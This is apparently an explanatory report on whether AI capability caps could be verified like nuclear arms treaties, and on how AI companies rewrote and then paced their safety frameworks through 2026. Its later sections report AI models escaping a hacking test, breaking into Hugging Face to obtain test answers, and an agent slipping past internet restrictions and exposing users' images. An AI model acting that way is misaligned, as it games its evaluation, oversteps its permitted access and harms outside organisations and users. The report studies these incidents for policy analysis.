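There is more evidence about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Seven members pursued them anyway. None obtained them while still in the treaty, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors at first concentrated on declared facilities, and no country tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from those. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which routine inspections missed. Governments strengthened the inspection system after discovering how close Iraq had come to a bomb.

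Even the stronger inspections often leave questions open. For 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries subject to them had undeclared nuclear activities. A government that was ready to leave an AI treaty over any inconclusive inspection would probably not stay in it for long.

A treaty's good record may also reflect which countries joined. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all have nuclear weapons. Comparing them with the members makes the treaty look extremely effective, but countries that wanted the bomb had a reason to stay out. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016), a statistical study, tried to correct for this by estimating countries' preferences from the other treaties they had joined. It still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This suggests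 that the treaty had some effect, though no such estimate can fully capture a government's private intentions.

The same problem affects treaties between great powers. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a strategic arms treaty whose limits applied for only one day. American intelligence could not confidently verify Russian compliance, but expected it because a larger arsenal would cost Russia too much. This was a shallow agreement in Downs and colleagues' terms, so compliance with it proves little.

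### The case that AI is similar enough

Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues describe compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." A few countries lead in AI, as in the early nuclear age, and all of them could suffer if an AI system escaped control.

Baker argues that, with preparation, inspectors could verify rules on large training runs without facing worse problems than nuclear inspectors overcame. The argument takes three likely objections in turn:

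- **Secrecy.** Governments might not want to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear missiles. Inspectors would need methods of checking chips that did not expose the models or data on them.
- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centers would cost no more than, or about as much as, the nuclear inspections that states already accept. Engineers would also have to make the verification equipment in the chips affordable.
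- **Lack of precedent.** Every one of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, which were more important to them. Governments could likewise begin with a limited system for AI and extend it later.

AI may be easier to control in one respect, because the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the sources of uranium and the facilities that process it. Governments also have experience of opening commercial sites to foreign officials, since nuclear inspections already cover many private energy companies.

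Baker's conclusion applies only to training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, and it assumes that states have agreed on a rule and want to verify it. Nuclear negotiators had seen what their weapons could do, whereas some of the dangers of AI are still predictions, and governments that are less afraid will probably accept less intrusive verification.

### The case that it is not

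Dodge and Hochberg (2026) attack the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense research group. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with nothing to count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing attack, and an inspector would see no difference between the two uses. They expect China to sign an agreement, cheat, and gain on the United States, where courts would enforce the rules. They want the United States instead to deny China advanced chips and develop AI as quickly as possible.

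The point about legal briefs and phishing is a strong objection to rules on how people use AI. It is a weaker objection to a cap on training, because inspectors would need to know how much compute a developer had used, not what anyone planned to do with the model, and it is easier to measure chips and electricity than intentions.

Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time and electricity cannot be inspected or capped, yet their own policy depends on controlling where chips go. A government could reply that a treaty would require access to Chinese data centers and blocking exports does not, but smuggling would undermine both. Dodge and Hochberg cite criminal charges in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organizations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. These cases show that current enforcement is weak, which is a reason to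 expect trouble under a treaty but does not prove that chips cannot be tracked.

The record of Soviet and Russian cheating varies greatly by agreement. The enormous Soviet biological weapons program supports Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism, but the convention it violated had no inspections. Under the three nuclear treaties with extensive inspections, Baker found only one allegation by either government of a serious secret violation, which concerned the Russian missile. Inspections may have deterred cheating, or the two sides may have accepted inspections only where they had little wish to cheat. Either way, Chinese cheating is less certain than Dodge and Hochberg suggest.

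Their claim that a slowdown would help China also depends on China cheating, since a freeze that both countries obeyed would preserve the American lead. And they mainly consider what each country might gain over the other. A government that thought a race could end in disaster for both might accept some risk of Chinese cheating to avoid the race.

A harder difference to deal with is that models, unlike missiles, can be copied. The parties to the INF Treaty could watch each other destroy missiles, but a developer that deleted a forbidden model in front of inspectors might have kept a copy, and a thief could have made another. A treaty would therefore work much better if it stopped developers from training a dangerous model than if it required them to give one up afterward.

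Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors also never had to work out what software was doing. Scientists might solve that problem with verification equipment built into chips, but they cannot draw on nuclear experience to do so.

AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. One proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the compute threshold. Other researchers recommend revising it as often as every couple of months. The superpowers needed seven years to get from SALT I to a limit on missiles with MIRVs.

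Finally, nuclear cheating offered little chance of a decisive victory. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, acknowledged that the United States and the Soviet Union could each still destroy the other after absorbing a full first strike. A few hundred hidden missiles would not have changed this, so each country could take years to investigate a suspected breach and decide what to do. If a secret AI project could give its owner a permanent lead, the other parties would not have that much time.

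## How AI companies rewrote their own limits, from 2023 to early 2026

Several AI companies have set their own limits by publishing safety frameworks, which state the safeguards a company will have in place before its models pass given levels of capability. These frameworks are the closest thing to a capability cap that frontier developers have tried to follow. Unlike a party to a treaty, a company can change its framework without anyone else's consent.

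### The promises of 2023

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. It sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", with the company's models of the time at level 2 (Anthropic, 2023). A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, such as a biological attack, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic said it would not train such a model until it had strong protections against theft, or release one until experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling" or delay deployment.

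Under this limit, Anthropic could make its models as capable as it liked as long as its safeguards kept up, whereas a cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose would apply no matter how good the safeguards were.

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so this schedule, unlike a fixed cap on operations, would not become laxer as algorithms improved. The tests were also meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous.

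OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk remained "critical". DeepMind's framework was more tentative. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that DeepMind called it exploratory and listed safeguards that it might require, depending on test results.

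### Small changes as the limits came closer

Anthropic revised its policy three times before the major rewrite of 2026. These are some of the changes, with the company's reasons, from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026):

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough tests | Looser |
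| October 2024 | Early signs of self-replication no longer trigger level 3 automatically | They would not need level 3 safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research | Progress could outrun the company's ability to test for danger | Stricter |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Looser |
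| March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programs | Some abilities need more than level 3 safeguards | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees would add little risk | Looser |

None of these reasons mentions competition, but the timing of some changes suggests it may have played a part. Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied level 3 safeguards. Less than two months earlier, it had dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level.

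The company also changed rules it had failed to keep. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The 2024 policy gave the company more time between tests and no longer required the margin. Anthropic says the lapses posed minimal risk and that nobody yet knows how to measure such a margin reliably.

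This pattern fits the suspicion that companies loosen limits once obeying them becomes burdensome. But companies also learn the most about a threshold when their models get close to it, and may revise it for that reason, so the timing alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic did keep the central promise when it first mattered. It could not rule out that a new model had reached level 3, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it later said their cost had been reasonable. In Downs and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of compliance with a fairly shallow commitment, because the company never had to stop training while its rivals advanced.

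### OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous models

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the new version, a model has "High" capability if, for example, it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model has "Critical" capability if, for example, it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

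OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework made AI self-improvement its own category and removed persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. According to The Decoder, the rewrite came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Comparing the two versions in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

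The rule on Critical models is less firm than it looks, because OpenAI itself decides what safeguards would end the halt. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The 2025 text had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but the company was still writing its strictest rules just as they were about to apply.

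### Clauses about rivals

In 2023, Anthropic refused to use other companies' recklessness as an excuse. It wrote in a footnote that its safety levels should not take account of the risks from rivals' models, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed a much broader exception in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), and OpenAI added its own version six months later.

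| Policy | What a rival must do | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Develop AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Substantially loosen its restrictions | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so endanger the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate |
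| OpenAI, 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and remain safer than the rival |

In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind similarly said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted comparable ones.

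Clauses like these can lead one company after another to loosen its limits. Suppose three companies each block 95% of attempts to misuse their models, and one then cuts its safeguards and blocks only 50%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the other two could go down to 60% and still be safer than the first. The first company could then cut its safeguards again to regain its advantage, and the others could follow, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all three.

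OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop this, depending on the kind of danger. If terrorists can already get instructions for making a weapon from one unguarded model, a second model that gives the same instructions may add little risk. But suppose five companies each have an unguarded model with an independent 10% chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 41%, yet each company could truthfully say that securing its own model would lower it by less than seven percentage points. The argument that one more unguarded model hardly matters is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control.

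Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out OpenAI's clause. One of them was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI. But there is a reasonable case for having such a clause. A company that kept expensive safeguards after its rivals dropped theirs might lose its customers without making the world much safer. If it expected to give up the safeguards in that situation, saying so in advance would be more honest, and the clause sets conditions that an unplanned retreat might not meet. The clause could also deter a rival from cutting its safeguards, since the rival would lose its advantage once others did the same.

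The escalator clauses of the naval treaties served a similar purpose, but the 1936 clause required the parties to consult each other first. OpenAI promises to announce a change, not to consult its rivals, and it would judge for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable. It also promises to confirm the facts rigorously, which the United States could not do before it invoked the naval clause in 1938. Companies seldom know much about the protections on a competitor's unreleased models, so they might rarely be able to use a clause like OpenAI's honestly.

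### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and ended its unilateral commitment to pause, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

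Its announcement, Anthropic (2026), gives three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low. Those tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- **Politics.** Governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, so a company that reached a threshold could not count on them to restrain its rivals.
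- **Requirements that no company could meet alone.** Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have made the rules for higher levels easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, every developer make a strong argument that even the best-funded states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and outside review, but it does not promise any particular level of safety.

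The company also promised to publish goals for its safety work and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other developers create, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve that report.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

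| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
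| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

Under the first of these promises, Anthropic would take as much care as its lead allowed, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public. The second promise resembles cooperation in a stag hunt. Both promises require good evidence about projects that competitors keep secret, so uncertainty would usually leave Anthropic free to continue, whereas under the old policy, uncertainty about a model's abilities had led to stricter safeguards.

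### How people judged the change

Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change partly because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but it preferred a company that was honest about its constraints to one that maintained a promise it could not fulfill.

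Anthropic's reasoning in 2023 supports a harsher view. It foresaw that companies would point to each other's models, and said that this did not make the risk from its own models acceptable. The timing is also a reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, though it judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not.

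The new policy may still be better than one that Anthropic would have abandoned at the last moment, because regulators now know not to rely on a voluntary pause. This helps only if someone else imposes a limit, and Anthropic said that governments were moving slowly.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it has not promised to pause. Outsiders could see whether Anthropic had broken its 2023 promise, but they would find it hard to show that it had not strongly considered a pause.

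### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels.

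Four more companies joined later. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, so about 60% of the signatories had kept the promise to publish one, which is the easiest to check. The promise not to build an intolerably risky model is much harder to assess, because each company defines "intolerable" for itself and can change the definition. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise, since it allows the company to continue partly because others are taking risks too. But the commitments have no inspectors or penalties, and no one has the authority to say whether a signatory has broken them.

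### Stricter practices that rivals copied

Companies have also copied each other's precautions. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and it points out that some competitors have adopted similar filters to block help with biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced which dangers it chose to track.

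California, New York and the European Union have since made some of this compulsory by requiring frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which accompanies its voluntary framework, describes how the company meets such requirements. Companies can still rewrite their voluntary promises, but they must publish a plan unless the law changes.

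The practices that spread were mostly reports, tests and filters, which a company can adopt while continuing to compete. Anthropic's 2026 policy states this preference explicitly. The company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it would cost no more to use, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. There is no case of one frontier developer pausing and the others following, although several have discussed pacing since the summer of 2026.

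### Which pressures a treaty would remove

Competition was only one cause of these revisions. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that companies should publish imperfect rules early and improve them often, as they do with their products, because mature methods of managing AI risk could take decades to develop. On this view, critics should focus less on the rigor of each version and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions. The argument explains the changes to testing schedules fairly well, but it is less persuasive about the pause commitment, which Anthropic dropped mainly because of what other developers might do.

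A treaty that bound every frontier developer would weaken that reason, if each could see that the others were complying. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence of them, and inspections could supply that evidence. Governments could also help companies protect their models from foreign spies, which Anthropic says it cannot do alone.

Ambiguous test results would be a bigger problem under a treaty. When Anthropic was unsure, it could apply stricter safeguards without anyone else's agreement. Two rival governments would have to agree on whether a model had crossed the cap, and the country that built it would have a strong incentive to interpret the results in its own favor.

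Revising the rules would also be slower under a treaty. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, some looser and some stricter. If each revision had needed a rival's consent, Anthropic could not have dropped its promise to pause so easily, but it might also have waited years to add a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

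## The attempt by AI companies to slow down together since summer 2026

For three years, frontier developers rewrote their safety frameworks separately. In the summer of 2026, several of them began to discuss slowing down together. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused or delayed some of their training, but no two developers had agreed on a limit.

### The employees' letter

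In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress.

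The letter soon had 1,293 signatures, according to the Financial Express article *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic told CNN they agreed with it. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

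The signers wanted the means to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign. In their comments, the signers disagreed widely about the next step. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another company, wanted developers to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only if countries did it together. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that insiders feared a race, but weak evidence that they would support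 any particular limit.

### OpenAI pauses after a break-in

The week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. The models worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

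On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the decision to the break-in and to early signs that the coming Astra model would reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring, while smaller training runs continued.

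The pause delayed GPT-6 Astra only briefly. OpenAI had launched it by September 11, and people were using it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told employees that same week that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement looked difficult.

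### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown that a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

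Amodei had seen little point in the pause others proposed in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026, models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study those problems directly. He believed an extra year or two of such work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

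The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains its models, and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
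3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that all sides can verify.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Evaluators could do similar work under a treaty, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched the exits of each other's missile factories. But METR came at Anthropic's invitation, and a rival government would want inspectors who had a right to stay. It would also have to trust that they were not hiding anything for the company or its country.

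Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump and Chinese state media both rejected the proposal.

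A company gives up almost nothing by publicly supporting pacing. It may even benefit from doing so with no intention of slowing down, if rivals believe it and slow down themselves. A promise to admit outside evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gives up some secrecy and outsiders can find out whether it has kept its word.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. Each company is to have four layers of control:

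- systems that monitor its models during training and use, for dangerous abilities and for unintended behavior such as hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

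None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may improve it, so a company could comply fully and still race as fast as it can. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* adds that the signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that some had publicly asked for stronger rules that same month. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the agreement is very shallow.

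Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced products meant to make its AI more capable and more independent in everyday life.

### What Anthropic adopted in November

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announces restraints on Anthropic and proposes others for every frontier developer. The table combines details from The Straits Times, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

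| Measure | Who it binds | Length and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Later start to pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if safety work falls short |
| Wait before a new frontier model may help build future ones | Anthropic | 14 days, with safety work exempt |
| No general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Until it can detect misuse better |
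| Legal wait before a new frontier model may help build future ones | Every frontier developer, if Congress agrees | 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend |
| Ban on training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Every frontier developer, if Congress agrees | Until the safeguards catch up |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that the delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses, was not a response to a security incident. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

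Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. The delay also went further than Anthropic's February policy required, so a single company can show some restraint despite competition.

The delay seems small compared with how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Even if Anthropic had made no progress during the six weeks, a year that included the delay would still bring about 1.8 times as much improvement as a year at the old pace. In fact, the company could keep improving its existing models while it waited.

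The effect of the waiting period depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic released frontier models on September 22 and November 9, 48 days apart. A 14-day wait for each new model would lengthen that interval by 29% if no useful work happened during the wait, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it two to three times as long. The true delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model and a company could use the wait to run safety tests it would have needed anyway.

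Enforcing a wait under a treaty would be difficult. Inspectors would need to see which models a company's researchers were using and for what, and to separate safety research from work on capabilities, even though some projects are both. An evaluator embedded in the company might manage this, but satellite images and chip counts would not help.

### OpenAI's adjustable cap

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own. They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as they became more confident in their safety methods. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), they also wanted companies to prove their safeguards were adequate at each new level of capability, but they neither explained how anyone would enforce this nor mentioned a role for government.

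The proposed limit is close to a cap that a treaty might contain, and it has the same measurement problem. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that scores are hard to compare across companies and miss much of what a model gains by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published figures also came from its private code, so outsiders could not check them.

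The condition for raising the limit is open to pressure too. Finke warns that companies could meet its wording without reducing the danger. If the decision depended on the developers' own confidence, those most eager to advance would have the strongest incentive to feel confident.

Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September after several safety incidents, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. In one incident, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used public chatbot services, which exposed users' images.

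### What rivals did in the same weeks

In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement." Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before his second.

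Models take a long time to develop, and developers had probably done much of the work on these before September 12. The releases therefore do not prove that the companies were speeding up while calling for a slowdown, or that Google rejected Amodei's proposal. For the same reason, Anthropic's delay will not affect its products until 2027, so its autumn releases do not show that the delay was a sham.

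The incidents of that summer and autumn make the pauses hard to interpret as well. OpenAI stopped training after its models had broken into other organizations' systems, when a pause also protected it from lawsuits and bad publicity. A company might behave differently if a treaty required it to stop training a model that had caused no trouble.

In this period, two close rivals each accepted a delay of some weeks without a binding promise from the other. Nobody has yet tested whether either would accept a six-month delay, or would keep waiting while a competitor passed it. Better evidence should come when Anthropic decides in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining, and when other developers decide whether to copy its 14-day wait.

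### Why companies ask for government help

A law requiring a slowdown would bind developers that prefer not to slow down, and would remove the antitrust risk for those that want to do so together. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Any company may delay its own model, but if several agreed to delay theirs together, a court might see a conspiracy to withhold better products from customers.

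Acting for the sake of safety might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against it. Safety standards that leave companies free to compete carry less legal risk than a shared limit on progress. This is probably why Amodei's first step requires no agreement between companies, while the second may need government support.

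Altman had raised the same difficulty in July. He thought the hardest part was finding a way to slow down that would not shut out smaller competitors or look like collusion, according to Inc. Russia. At that time OpenAI still opposed direct government regulation of models and wanted independent industry bodies to check them.

The White House accord gives companies an occasion to discuss standards, but because it is voluntary, it cannot exempt them from antitrust law. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce that law, has described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy to keep out competitors by raising their costs. A treaty would largely remove the antitrust obstacle, since each company would be obeying its own country's law and would not need to agree on anything with its rivals.

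Amodei wants companies to work on voluntary standards because laws take time to pass, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Embedded evaluators could give each company some assurance that the others were following those standards.

### Investors and stock listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. A listed company has to explain any costly delay to shareholders, who can sell immediately if they dislike it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

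Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because a listing would be unwise while it had so much safety work to do. ABC Color's *Altman afirma que "sería poco aconsejable" sacar OpenAI a bolsa* (2026) reports that staying private would help it avoid outside financial pressure. But OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those investors would also expect growth, even if they could not sell their shares as easily as public shareholders.

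Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's second essay, so the stock market's first reaction to the company's delay was not negative. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because the stock was joining a major index that evening and some funds had to buy it. Investors had also known about the delay since October, when the prospectus mentioned a delay of "more than a month".

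A stock market listing helps outsiders check a company's promises, because false statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. Outsiders had no way to confirm Anthropic's original schedule, but because of these penalties even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the delay, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Securities law could give treaty inspectors a little extra evidence in countries with strict disclosure rules, though not about secret state projects.

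### Objections to pacing

Some critics think pacing mainly benefits the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation aimed at developers who can afford large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and keep others from entering the market. AI Central makes a similar case against the accord, whose four layers match what its signatories already have but smaller companies would need to build.

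This objection is stronger against audits than against a waiting period, because audits cost a small company proportionally more. A waiting period like Anthropic's applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow a leader while followers caught up. A limit on everyone's rate of progress would be more likely to keep the current leaders ahead. Alberto notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominated the frontier when Amodei proposed such a limit.

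Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says a lot about making AI trustworthy but nothing about the officials who would have the power to stop it. Any treaty body that decided when to raise a cap would need to address this complaint, since governments and companies would both have reason to influence the body's decisions.

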